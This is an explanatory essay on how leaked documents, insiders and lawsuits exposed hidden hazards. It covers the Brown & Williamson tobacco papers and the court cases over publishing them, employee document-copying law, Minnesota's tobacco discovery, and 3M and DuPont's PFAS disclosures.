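According to SNAC's archival database entry *Glantz, Stanton A*, the Court of Appeal refused a restraining order on 23 June, and on 29 June the California Supreme Court turned down the company's request to block the release of the papers. Helmore, in *US tobacco company loses 'addiction' case*, also wrote that the Supreme Court ruled that the university could release them, but said this overturned a lower court. It cannot have done so, because the lower court had already sided with the university.

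The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995) gives the fullest account of the procedure. It explains that the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to extend the temporary ban and did not address the merits. This is almost certainly right, because it fits the dates and the trial court's ruling. The library put the papers on the internet straight away. No appeals court seems ever to have decided whether the library was entitled to publish them, so *Regents* remains a trial judge's ruling that other courts need not follow.

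Even after the court win, more than 30 commercial publishers turned down the book that Glantz and his colleagues had written from the documents. The publishers' lawyers agreed that a libel suit would fail, but warned that getting even a frivolous one dismissed could be expensive. The University of California Press published the book as *The Cigarette Papers* in May 1996, and by that September nobody had sued.

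### The person who takes and the person who publishes

The Kentucky court restrained Williams, who had taken the papers and owed duties to the firm and its client. The California court refused to restrain a library that had not taken the papers and owed no such duties. In 2001 the US Supreme Court endorsed much the same distinction in *Bartnicki v. Vopper*.

An unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, in which one talked of blowing off the front porches of school board members. Someone left the tape in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who passed it to the radio host Frederick Vopper, and Vopper played it on air. Federal law made it illegal to disclose a recording that one had reason to know was illegally made. The court held, by six votes to three, that the First Amendment still protected Vopper, because he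 had no part in the interception, he had received the tape lawfully, and the subject was of public concern.

The library would have a strong case under that test. Glantz received the box without asking for it, two years after Williams had left the firm, and whether cigarettes are addictive is a matter of great public concern. Scruggs's position is less clear. He could not have induced the copying, which had ended in 1992, but he later supported Williams financially, and Brown & Williamson could argue that he had encouraged Williams to break the injunction.

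*Bartnicki* does not protect every publisher, however. Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress how narrow the ruling was, and the majority opinion expressly left the disclosure of trade secrets undecided. Lower courts have ruled both ways on trade secrets. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from posting confidential papers that Ford's employees had leaked. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held, in a case about software for unlocking DVDs, that a judge may forbid the posting of a trade secret by someone who knew or should have known it was improperly acquired. The court thought the code had little to do with any public debate. Publishing a company's toxicity data would probably get more protection than publishing its formula, but a publisher holding a file with both could not be sure.

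A similar split appeared in a 2007 ruling on leaked documents about the drug Zyprexa, which were under a protective order. According to InformationWeek (2007), a federal judge ordered the documents returned to the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, and barred the doctor and the lawyer responsible for the leak from distributing them further. He declined to extend the ban to websites because it would be hard to enforce, which gives them weaker protection than a right to publish would.

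### The laundering objection

A lawyer for Brown & Williamson said the California ruling invited people to steal documents and "launder them through the UCSF library". If a thief cannot lawfully publish a document but anyone he sends it to can, he can get it published by mailing it to someone else. The dissenting justices in *Bartnicki* made a related argument. The law punishes people who receive stolen goods because this makes theft less worthwhile, and the justices thought it should treat stolen conversations the same way.

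The *Bartnicki* majority said the law should punish the person who broke it, more harshly if necessary, and leave the innocent recipient free to speak. That works only if the offender can be found and has something to lose. The interceptor in *Bartnicki* was never identified, and Williams had almost no money when he copied the documents.

Greene had a better answer, although the appeals court distanced itself from much of what he said. He argued that if the word "stolen" were enough to suppress a document, any company that had hidden a danger could shift the argument from the danger to how the evidence got out. His answer is persuasive for papers that reveal a serious hazard. It does not apply to Silberman's psychiatric records, and it is less convincing for a client's private exchanges with its lawyers, some of which were among the Brown & Williamson papers.

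### Employees who copy documents today

An employee who copies company documents, as Williams did, still risks being fired, sued by the employer, or prosecuted.

If the employer fires the employee for copying, many courts weigh several factors to decide whether a retaliation law protects it. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky considered a claims adjuster who had joined an equal-pay suit against her employer. She sent her lawyers confidential claim files, which had nothing to do with pay, to help her remember incidents that she thought were retaliation. The court looked at:

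- how she obtained the documents
- whom she gave them to
- what they contained
- why she handed them over
- what the employer's privacy policy covered
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

She had obtained the files innocently through her work and shown them only to her lawyers. She still lost, mainly because the files were irrelevant to her suit and she could have written down what she remembered instead.

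New Jersey's Supreme Court was more generous to employees in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive whom the company had passed over in favour of a man, copied more than 1,800 pages for her discrimination suit. The court considered most of the *Niswander* factors, as well as how much the disclosure disrupted the business and whether a ruling against the employee would undermine the discrimination law. It held that the company could have fired her for the bulk copying, but not for her lawyer's use of one document, the man's performance appraisal, to question a witness.

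Employees can seldom predict the result of such a test. Both cases concerned people gathering evidence for their own discrimination suits, and courts may weigh the factors differently for someone who copies evidence of a public hazard. Williams would probably have failed either test, because he secretly took thousands of pages belonging to his employer's client and his lawyer then asked for money.

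Winning such a claim does not rule out prosecution. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey court allowed the prosecution of a school board clerk who had taken hundreds of documents for her suit against the board. The employer may also sue for breach of contract. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a federal appeals court saw some merit in a public policy defence for people who take evidence of fraud against the government, but refused to apply one to an employee who had copied tens of thousands of pages indiscriminately.

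The clearest protection is the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. Employers must mention it in new confidentiality agreements, and an employer that fails to do so cannot recover exemplary (punitive) damages or legal fees under the act from an employee who was not notified.

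The immunity does not cover disclosures to reporters, universities or the public. An employee who knows of a danger that breaks no law may not qualify, and the section does not excuse getting into files without authority. It also does not address suits for breach of contract. Even when the immunity applies, the employee may have to prove it in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee who had given company documents to his lawyer asked a federal judge to dismiss the company's suit because of the immunity. The judge refused because the facts were not yet established, and ordered him to return the documents.

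If the immunity had existed in 1994, it might have covered giving the papers to Waxman in confidence, but not sending a box to Glantz. An employee today takes much less risk by noting what a document is and where the company keeps it, then telling an agency or lawyer what to ask for, as Wigand did for the FDA.

### What became of Williams

Alan Morrison of the consumer group Public Citizen joined Williams's Louisville lawyer, Fox DeMoisey, as co-counsel, according to the Online Archive of California. Scruggs gave Williams $3,000 a month for more than a year and bought him a house in Ocean Springs, Mississippi, and a 30-foot sailboat. Critics said that Scruggs was paying for stolen documents. The payments were a fair reason to doubt Williams's account of his motives, but they didn't change what Yeaman had written in his memo.

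Brown & Williamson eventually dropped its suits against both men, and they agreed not to pursue their claims against the company. Scruggs paid Williams $1.5 million, the Los Angeles Times reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Williams lived quietly in the Virgin Islands, Florida and Mississippi, and died of a heart attack in November 2013 at 72.

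## Did insiders or lawsuits reveal more about the tobacco industry?

Lawsuits revealed far more pages than insiders did. Merrell Williams leaked about 4,000 pages, while a lawsuit Minnesota filed three months later forced the cigarette makers to hand over about 35 million. But Minnesota took four years to get them, and many were decades old. Several insiders had told Congress or the FDA what they knew before the state sued.

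### The lawsuits before 1994

Smokers began suing in 1954, and for four decades the industry paid them nothing. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, tried in 1960, the companies persuaded a jury that smoking had not caused the plaintiff's cancer. Reynolds had in its files a 1953 survey by its own scientist, Claude Teague, who found that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) reports that the jury never saw the survey. All three writers represented Minnesota against the industry, so this is the winning side's account, but they quote the documents and court orders at length.

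Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, sued Philip Morris, Liggett and Lorillard in August 1983. Her lawyers won the first order forcing the industry to release thousands of pages of confidential papers. Her case and other suits of the 1980s produced about 1.7 million pages, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999). Brown & Williamson produced only 1,350 of those pages, and its British parent produced none. In 1988 a jury cleared Philip Morris and Lorillard but awarded $400,000 against Liggett, and an appeals court overturned that award.

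The same law firms brought *Haines v. Liggett Group*. In 1992 Judge H. Lee Sarokin read documents that the companies were withholding as privileged and found enough evidence of fraud to apply the crime-fraud exception. He wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The appeals court set his ruling aside because he had relied on evidence that was not before the magistrate who first decided the dispute. It also removed him from the case because of his remarks. No court had settled the privilege claims by 1993, when the plaintiffs' firm asked to withdraw after ten years of tobacco litigation, citing the cost.

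Part of the industry's strategy was to make lawsuits expensive for smokers. A lawyer for Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company won these cases by making the other side spend all its money. The companies resisted even basic requests for information until a judge ordered them to comply. They then obtained confidentiality orders that prevented the next smoker's lawyer from using what the last one had found.

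### What Minnesota demanded

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in August 1994. They wanted it to repay the cost of treating smokers and to change its conduct. In the 1980s the companies had argued that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them. That argument was weaker against a state and an insurer, which had paid for the treatment but had not chosen to take the risks.

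Many lawyers thought the leaked papers and the New Jersey documents had made further discovery unnecessary. The companies offered Minnesota only what they had already produced elsewhere. The state refused the offer and asked for the companies' documents on smoking and health, nicotine, advertising and the destruction of records. The companies' lawyers objected that they did not understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive".

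In 1995 Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered the parties to put their documents in a depository near Minneapolis. The British companies used a second one in Guildford, England. Walburn recalled that the state's lawyers read the pages one at a time, including thousands about tobacco beetles, and copied one to two per cent of the pages in Minneapolis.

They also wanted the indexes that the companies' lawyers had been compiling since the 1980s. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its index. The companies first claimed to have no index that the judge's order covered, then argued that the indexes were work product, material that lawyers prepare for litigation and can usually withhold. Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over each document's number, date, author, recipients, title and type, but let them black out anything that revealed a lawyer's thinking. He estimated that five lawyers,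 each reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day, would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected.

The dispute over the indexes lasted 16 months and reached the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear it. Minnesota's lawyers could then see which documents existed, including many that the companies were withholding, and request specific ones.

Some papers were abroad, and Philip Morris did sensitive research at a laboratory in Cologne. Its former research director, Thomas Osdene, had written a note about shipping documents there and destroying letters sent to his home. When Minnesota's lawyers asked him about it under oath, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. In March 1997, Judge Fitzpatrick found that Philip Morris had tried to hide information by failing to search its affiliates' files. American Tobacco never fully obeyed a similar order, so Fitzpatrick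 told the jury it could assume that the missing research would have hurt the company's case.

### How Minnesota got past privilege

The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged. Minnesota first argued that scientific research is not legal advice, even if a company sends it through its lawyers. Reynolds, for example, claimed privilege over more than 2,500 research reports by its scientist Frank Colby, saying he wrote them as a consultant to its legal department. When asked under oath whether he had done this work for the whole company, Colby answered that it was "channeled through the lawyers".

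The state's second argument was that the crime-fraud exception applied. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick found preliminary evidence that the companies had publicly denied or played down risks they knew about, and had used lawyers to suppress research. He cautioned that he had not concluded anyone committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. The companies could rebut the finding before Mark Gehan, the special master the judge had appointed to examine the privilege claims.

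Fitzpatrick calculated that Gehan would need 12,500 hours to look at every document, even at five minutes each, so he told both sides to work out subject categories. The companies refused to suggest any, so he adopted the state's list. Gehan read a sample from each category before making a recommendation for the whole category. The companies wanted a separate decision on every document, which was a reasonable objection because a sample cannot show that every document in a category is unprotected. But Gehan told them in advance which of the disputed papers he would read, and let them argue in private and call witnesses. Once they knew his selection, they withdrew their privilege claims on many of those papers, which suggests that they had claimed privilege too broadly.

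Liggett settled with the state and gave up its privilege over about 2,000 documents, but the other companies still tried to keep them secret. Gehan asked whether the companies had more likely than not engaged in crime or fraud, which he took to include failing to research their products' safety and failing to warn customers. In September 1997 he recommended releasing 834 of the Liggett documents.

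In February 1998, during the trial, Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 of the rest, some because they had never been privileged and others because of the crime-fraud exception. Fitzpatrick agreed in March. Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to intervene but said it was not ruling on whether the category procedure was proper. On 6 April, the US Supreme Court refused to delay the release, and the companies handed over the documents.

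One of the documents was a 1955 review of studies on smoking and lung cancer by Alan Rodgman, a Reynolds scientist. It contained no legal advice, and some of the research it summarised had been published. Another paper, by Reynolds's outside lawyers, recorded that Teague believed the company's general counsel had advised collecting and destroying his 1953 survey. In a memo, Reynolds discussed removing research reports from its files if its defence in lawsuits required it. The Minnesota Daily reported that no evidence presented in court on the day the memo appeared proved that any company had done so.

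McCallum (1998) reported in *Court official recommends chunk of tobacco documents stay sealed* that Gehan recommended keeping more than 200,000 documents secret. Minnesota had therefore opened only about one in six of the withheld documents. Imwinkelried and McCall, in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, criticised Gehan for relying only on traditional privilege rules and neglecting the public's interest in product safety research.

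### From the settlements to a public archive

The Minnesota case settled on 8 May 1998, just before it would have gone to the jury. The companies agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million, and to keep both depositories open to the public for ten years.

In November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states. It required them to pay those states every year, post the documents from the states' lawsuits on public websites, and keep adding to them until 2010. The American companies had already announced such websites to keep Congress from passing a disclosure law, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail*.

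The Justice Department sued the industry in 1999 under the civil part of the federal racketeering law. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler (no relation to the FDA's David Kessler) ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking. Unlike Fitzpatrick's preliminary finding, this was a judgment after a full trial. *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (MPR News, 2006) reported that she ordered the companies to keep supplying documents to the Minnesota depository and to put them online. The order covered everything they produced in American smoking-and-health lawsuits over the next 15 years.

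The government and the companies then disagreed about how the online databases should work. In 2011 Philip Morris and Reynolds agreed to pay $6.25 million to improve public access, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds Settle with Justice Department*, and Lorillard later added $650,000. The money went to the University of California, San Francisco, whose library had published the leaked Brown & Williamson papers in 1995. At the time, its tobacco archive held 13.7 million documents, or 79 million pages, and was growing by about 700,000 a year, UCSF reported. Researchers had used it for nearly 600 peer-reviewed articles. The companies had to keep releasing documents until 2021, so the archive has grown since.

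When the Minnesota depository closed to the public in August 2021, it still held about 851 boxes of privileged papers that even its own staff could not examine, according to *Memorandum Opinion and Order #114* (Friedman, 2021). Friedman, the federal judge then in charge of the racketeering case, was considering whether to return the boxes to the companies, send them to San Francisco to be kept under lock, or have them destroyed.

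### The scientists from Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain without harming the heart. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to inject themselves with nicotine, and that a given dose had less effect over time. Both results are signs of an addictive drug. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which he gave for the racketeering trial, DeNoble said that only directors and more senior managers could get copies of his reports.

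In June 1983 DeNoble briefed executives in New York. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab* (1994), he recalled one of them asking why he should risk a billion-dollar industry "on rats pressing levers for nicotine". Company lawyers were soon reading the laboratory's notebooks. In August, the month Cipollone sued, the company made DeNoble withdraw a paper that *Psychopharmacology* had accepted. It closed the laboratory in April 1984, and when he returned a few days later, the animals, cages and data were gone.

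Philip Morris kept paying both men until they found other jobs. But they had signed agreements to ask permission before disclosing their research. After they presented some of it at two conferences in 1986, a company lawyer threatened legal action, and they again withdrew the paper they had resubmitted to the journal. DeNoble said he was scared of being tied up in court by a very large corporation.

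The suppression became public through other scientists. Jack Henningfield of the National Institute on Drug Abuse had heard about it in 1983. He told David Kessler in March 1994, and Kessler disclosed the study to Representative Henry Waxman's subcommittee later that month. FDA investigators had contacted DeNoble in about February, by his account, and he had told them about his secrecy agreement. At the subcommittee's request, Philip Morris released both men from their agreements, and they testified on 28 April. The subcommittee already knew of the withdrawn study, but the two men could describe how the company had stopped the work.

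The company's files were less informative about why the nicotine programme ended. The 39,000 documents included a paper on the closure by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm for the industry. The firm found no internal record of the reason and inferred that its own critical analysis had prompted the decision. But it sent that analysis in July 1984, three months after the laboratory closed, which was too late to be the cause unless the lawyers had given the same advice earlier. DeNoble remembered managers telling him in 1983 that his data could be dangerous to the company. His account fits the dates better, although former employees have reasons to resent an employer.

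William Farone, Philip Morris's director of applied research from 1976 to 1984, and Ian Uydess, another of its scientists, gave statements to the FDA in 1996. The Clarion-Ledger reported that Uydess said the company manipulated nicotine levels, which its chief executive, William Campbell, had denied to Waxman's subcommittee in 1994. Farone explained how cigarette designers controlled nicotine and tar, and later testified for the government in the racketeering case.

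Minnesota's lawyers found supporting evidence in the files of Reynolds, a competitor of Philip Morris. Reynolds had analysed Marlboro cigarettes in 1973 to learn why they sold so well. It concluded that Philip Morris was deliberately raising the pH of the smoke, which puts more of the nicotine in a form the body absorbs quickly. Reynolds had inferred this from the product, whereas Farone and Uydess could explain practices they knew from inside Philip Morris.

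| Route | What it produced | When it reached the public | Cost to those who pursued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers' suits of the 1980s | About 1.7 million pages | Partly at trial in 1988; confidentiality orders restricted much of the rest | Ten years' work, after which the main law firm withdrew |
| Merrell Williams | About 4,000 pages | May 1994 | Lawsuit, court orders and the risk of jail |
| DeNoble and Mele | Testimony about a suppressed study | March and April 1994 | Lost jobs, a decade of near silence and legal threats |
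| Minnesota's suit | About 35 million pages | Mostly from 1998 | Nearly four years of litigation, with more than a dozen appeals |

### Did the insiders tell the lawyers what to ask for?

Jeffrey Wigand helped the FDA request specific Brown & Williamson papers. Rose Cipollone's lawyers could have used similar help when they sued Philip Morris, DeNoble's employer, because the jury did not believe that she was addicted. One of the lawyers, Cynthia Walters, told the Los Angeles Times in 1994 that more evidence of addiction would have been useful. Someone who knew about DeNoble's laboratory could have told them to ask for its results.

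The Minnesota case supports the claim less strongly. The state's lawyers asked for nearly all the companies' documents and used the companies' own indexes to find the important ones, which gave them much of the guidance that Wigand gave the FDA. They also had Williams's papers, which showed company lawyers steering research away from awkward results. But Sarokin had described the same practice in 1992, before the leak, using documents that smokers' lawyers had obtained through discovery, so Minnesota would probably have challenged the privilege claims even without Williams.

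Minnesota could probably have obtained most of the documents without any insider, once it was in court with enough money and a judge willing to enforce his orders. It is less certain that so many states would have sued without the insiders. In 1992 the legal scholar Robert Rabin thought it unlikely that new lawsuits would uncover egregious evidence of a cover-up. Even Ciresi and colleagues, who had reason to stress the value of their own discovery, credit the revelations of 1994 with setting off the new wave of suits. Mississippi's lawyers had Williams's papers when they sued in May of that year. Minnesota may have been planning its case before the leak, so the order of events does not prove that the leak prompted its suit. Still, the insiders probably did more to convince people that the files were worth going to court for than to tell Minnesota's lawyers which files to request.

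Insiders are hardest to replace when a company avoids keeping records. A Philip Morris vice president wrote that the company had gone to great pains to eliminate written contact with its Cologne laboratory. Discovery cannot recover a conversation that nobody wrote down, although lawyers can question the people who took part if they know whom to ask. Nor can it recover destroyed papers. For this reason, *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's international lobbying groups based on about 1,000 of the released documents, says it probably understates what those groups did.

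### What discovery depends on

A lawsuit usually needs someone who has already suffered harm and a legal claim that covers it. By 1994, smoking had injured millions of people, and the states had medical bills as evidence of their own losses. Minnesota also sued under consumer protection laws that did not require proof that anyone had relied on the companies' false statements. These laws helped the state when Gehan considered the crime-fraud exception, because he rejected the companies' argument that the state had to prove every element of ordinary fraud.

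Plaintiffs also need enough money to keep going when the defendant tries to exhaust them. Cipollone's lawyers ran out of resources, while Minnesota had a large law firm and an insurer as its partner.

Discovery reaches only companies that someone can sue. The American states did not sue Rothmans International, which had no significant cigarette manufacturing in the United States, and it never had to open its files. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* faced a similar obstacle with Japan Tobacco, which was not a party to the Master Settlement Agreement.

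Even a successful lawsuit can reveal evidence too late to warn the people at risk. Rodgman wrote his review of the lung cancer studies nine years before the US surgeon general declared in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Minnesota's lawyers did not receive the review until 1998.

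## What happened to chemical company scientists who found a hazard?

In 1997, Kris Hansen, a chemist at the Minnesota manufacturer 3M, found one of the company's chemicals in the blood of people who had never worked there. She spent several weeks checking the result and then told her boss, but she did not tell her story in public until 2024. Nobody is known to have sued her or threatened to enforce a contract against her. She kept quiet largely because the company told her the chemical was harmless, and she believed it.

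The chemical, PFOS, belongs to the PFAS family of fluorinated compounds. Their carbon-fluorine bonds make them resist oil, water and heat, and keep them from breaking down in nature. 3M put PFOS in firefighting foam. Other chemicals in the company's fabric spray, Scotchgard, and its food-packaging coating, Scotchban, turned into PFOS in the body. 3M also sold a related compound, PFOA, to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon.

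### What 3M knew by the end of the 1970s

In the 1970s two academic scientists, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, found a fluorochemical in human blood and asked 3M whether Scotchgard might be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M scientist, ran tests and identified the chemical as PFOS, but company lawyers urged his laboratory not to admit it. This account comes from notes Hansen took when she met Newmark in 1998. Newmark no longer remembered her or PFOS when a reporter called him for ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found in...* (2024), the investigation in which Hansen first spoke out. But she wrote the notes more than twenty years before she had any contact with the press, and a copy survived in 3M's files.

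In the late 1970s, 3M scientists also fed PFOS to rats every day, and half of those that received about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight died. A daily dose of 4.5 milligrams per kilogram could kill a monkey within weeks. The tests showed that PFOS was poisonous, but not that it was harming the public, because an ordinary person takes in far less. An internal report in 1979 called it "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended longer studies.

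That year 3M executives consulted Harold Hodge, a respected toxicologist, and told him part of what they knew. Hodge urged them to find out whether people had the chemicals in their bodies. If the levels were high and widespread and fell slowly, he said, "we could have a serious problem". The official meeting notes left out this warning, and 3M went on to make more of the chemicals.

### How Hansen ruled out a mistake

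Hansen was 28 and had been at 3M for about a year when her boss, Jim Johnson, asked her to check an odd result. An outside laboratory was measuring PFOS in the blood of 3M's factory workers. For comparison, it also tested American Red Cross blood that should have been clean, but it kept finding a contaminant.

She tested more blood with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their weight, and then with liquid chromatography, a more precise method. Both indicated PFOS. Her managers suggested that her equipment was contaminated, so she cleaned the spectrometer and then the whole laboratory, checked her syringes, bags and test tubes, and repeated the tests at the company that made the machines. She tested blood from hundreds of people, supplied by more than a dozen blood banks, and found PFOS in every sample.

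Hansen needed to find blood without PFOS, because a contaminated machine would also detect the chemical in every sample. Some samples collected in rural China in the 1980s and 1990s had no detectable PFOS, and neither did blood collected before 3M invented it. Swedish samples from 1957 and 1971 contained it. A laboratory fault could hardly have produced results that followed the sales of 3M's products so closely.

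One colleague, the epidemiologist Geary Olsen, gave Hansen vials of blood that tested positive for PFOS, then announced that the blood came from his horse. Hansen thought he was trying to humiliate her. She found that laboratory rats that ate more fish meal had more PFOS in their blood, which suggested that the chemical had spread through the food chain. Female rats were also passing it to their pups. Her team found 14 other fluorochemicals in human blood.

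### How her managers responded

When Hansen reported her first results, Johnson said "This changes everything" and closed his office door. He took early retirement soon after. He told ProPublica that he had found PFOS in the blood of the general public in the late 1970s, and that he hired the outside laboratory knowing what it would find. A report he wrote in 1991 on measuring PFOS supports part of his account. Johnson sent the report to Dale Bacon, who became Hansen's boss when Johnson left and questioned her findings. Bacon testified that he had heard about Taves and Guy's discovery by the 1980s.

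In early 1999 Hansen presented her work to 3M's chief executive, Livio DeSimone. As she remembers it, the executives asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed, while DeSimone appeared to fall asleep. Bacon then told her that another scientist would lead the PFOS research. She could run only the experiments a supervisor requested, had to give the data only to that supervisor, and was not to ask what the results meant.

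Bacon told the reporter that he did not remember specifics, and 3M did not answer questions about the meeting. Johnson's account closely matches Hansen's, but he had retired before the meeting, so Hansen is the main source for what happened there and for the reassignment.

3M did report her results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), without telling her. In May 1998 it informed the agency that it had found PFOS in blood from around the country, and a year later it reported the 14 other compounds. In the first report, 3M omitted the animal studies from the 1970s and stated that PFOS had caused no adverse effects at the levels measured in workers. In testimony to Congress, Evers (2019), a former DuPont engineer, quoted a 3M memo proposing that the company publish the studies of workers and animals first, so that it could cite them as reassurance when it published the levels in the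 general population.

In May 2000, under pressure from the EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. It told the press for the first time that it had found PFOS in blood from blood banks, and one executive called the discovery a "complete surprise".

### Why she spoke only in 2024

Hansen moved to 3M's medical devices team and avoided the subject for 19 years. She later explained that she was an expert in detecting chemicals, not in the harm they do, and that 3M's medical director had said the workers were fine. Her salary also helped support a family of five. When the reporter, Sharon Lerner, suggested that Hansen might not have wanted to know whether the company was poisoning people, Hansen agreed.

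In 2021 a former professor sent Hansen a television comedy segment about PFAS. She replied that it was full of inaccuracies, but when the professor asked her to name one, she could not. So she looked up the health research for the first time and found studies linking PFOS to weaker vaccine responses in children and to liver and thyroid problems. 3M eliminated her job in October 2022, and three months later she wrote to Lerner.

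### Richard Purdy's resignation letter

Another 3M scientist, Richard Purdy, had a clearer idea of the danger. He was an ecotoxicologist, who studied how chemicals affect wildlife. On 28 March 1999 he emailed his resignation to five people at 3M, including Bacon, and to Charles Auer and Richard Hefter at the EPA. In *Rich Purdy's resignation* (Purdy, 1999), he called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB". PCBs are a group of toxic industrial chemicals that Congress banned in the 1970s.

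Purdy complained that 3M had delayed his research and told the EPA too little. Tests had found PFOS in young eagles that had eaten only fish their parents caught in remote lakes, so the chemical had spread far from any factory. 3M had reported only that it had found PFOS in animals' blood, and it had waited until January 1999 to start telling customers how widespread the contamination was. He wrote that the company told staff not to write down their thoughts or discuss them by email, because opposing lawyers might obtain the messages in discovery.

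His most alarming claim, that there was a "greater than 100% probability" that PFOS was harming sea mammals, was also his weakest. A probability cannot exceed 100%, and he probably meant that the mammals' estimated exposure was higher than the level known to affect animals, which is how he later described the calculation to Minnesota Public Radio's *Toxic Traces* (2005). The estimate relied on preliminary data from fish meal, so the 3M committee that handled reports to the EPA had good reason to ask for a validated figure. But the company still had not finished that analysis three months later, which is harder to defend.

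3M's medical director, Larry Zobel, told Minnesota Public Radio that the company wanted final, validated data before it reported anything. Purdy said managers also had staff stamp whatever they wrote "attorney-client privilege". Zobel remembered the stamp but said the practice was brief and had little effect. A stamp cannot make a scientist's findings privileged, as the cigarette makers had learned in Minnesota a year before Purdy resigned.

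Purdy had announced that he would leave in April 1999, but managers persuaded him to stay, and he left in February 2000, three months before 3M announced the phase-out. The EPA had his letter throughout that time, but nothing shows how much it influenced the agency. FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he 'agonized' over PFAS chemicals in video deposition* reports that he repeated his description of PFOS in a 2002 interview with the Minnesota television station.

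The letter took longer to become widely known. In February 2006 a former state scientist quoted its line about PCB in a letter posted by PEER (2006), a group that supports environmental officials. Minnesota's attorney general later released the full text with other papers from the state's lawsuit against 3M. The Detroit Free Press reported on the letter in May 2019 in *Internal documents show 3M hid PFAS dangers for decades* (Matheny, 2019).

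3M told ProPublica and FOX 9 that its management of PFAS had evolved along with the science and society's expectations. It has admitted no wrongdoing. In 2006 it paid the EPA $1.5 million over accusations that included failing to report the chemicals' hazards promptly. It also settled lawsuits for $850 million with Minnesota and up to $12.5 billion with cities and towns with polluted water.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

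DuPont's researchers found in 1961 that PFOA could enlarge the livers of rats and rabbits. In the 1970s the company found high concentrations of PFOA in the blood of workers at Washington Works, its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. When 3M reported birth defects in rats in 1981, DuPont examined the babies of seven women who had worked with Teflon while pregnant, and two of the babies had eye defects. Seven births are too few to prove a cause, but the company learned that PFOA passed from mother to fetus. The EPA had no human evidence of this until 2001.

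By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA was in the local water supply. It set its own safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water, and in 1991 it found three times that amount in one water district. It told neither the residents nor the EPA. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared the industry's once-secret documents with the published research and found that the toxicity of PFAS was not publicly established until the late 1990s.

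The DuPont papers came out because of a farmer's dying cattle. Wilbur Tennant's land lay beside a DuPont landfill, and in 1998 he called Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. Bilott sued DuPont in 1999. *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (Rich, 2016) reports that a team of vets, half chosen by DuPont and half by the EPA, blamed the Tennants' poor feeding and care of the cattle. DuPont had not told the family that it had dumped 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA in the landfill, or that its own tests had found very high levels of PFOA in the creek where the cattle drank.

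Bilott's first requests for documents turned up nothing useful because he did not know which chemical to ask about. After he came across the name PFOA, he asked for everything on it. DuPont refused until a court ordered it to comply, then sent more than 110,000 unsorted pages. Rich writes that Bilott requested the court order in the fall of 2000 but confronted DuPont with the results in August, so one of the dates must be wrong. An insider could have saved Bilott months by telling him the name of the chemical. Orion magazine reported that even in 2002 only one laboratory could test for PFOA, and it had an exclusive contract with DuPont.

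The Tennants settled, but Bilott kept pursuing the matter. On 6 March 2001 he sent the EPA and other authorities a 972-page letter with 136 exhibits. DuPont asked a federal court to bar him from giving the government what he had learned in the case, and the court refused. By September, *Coming Clean* (2001) in the magazine Mother Jones was quoting DuPont memos from the 1990s, including one that discussed the risk that regulators would classify PFOA as a carcinogen.

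### What DuPont paid

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to tell the EPA immediately about evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, mostly for breaching this duty, and to spend $6.25 million on research and school science projects. The EPA (2005) called it the largest administrative penalty in its history. But the agency could have sought up to $313 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

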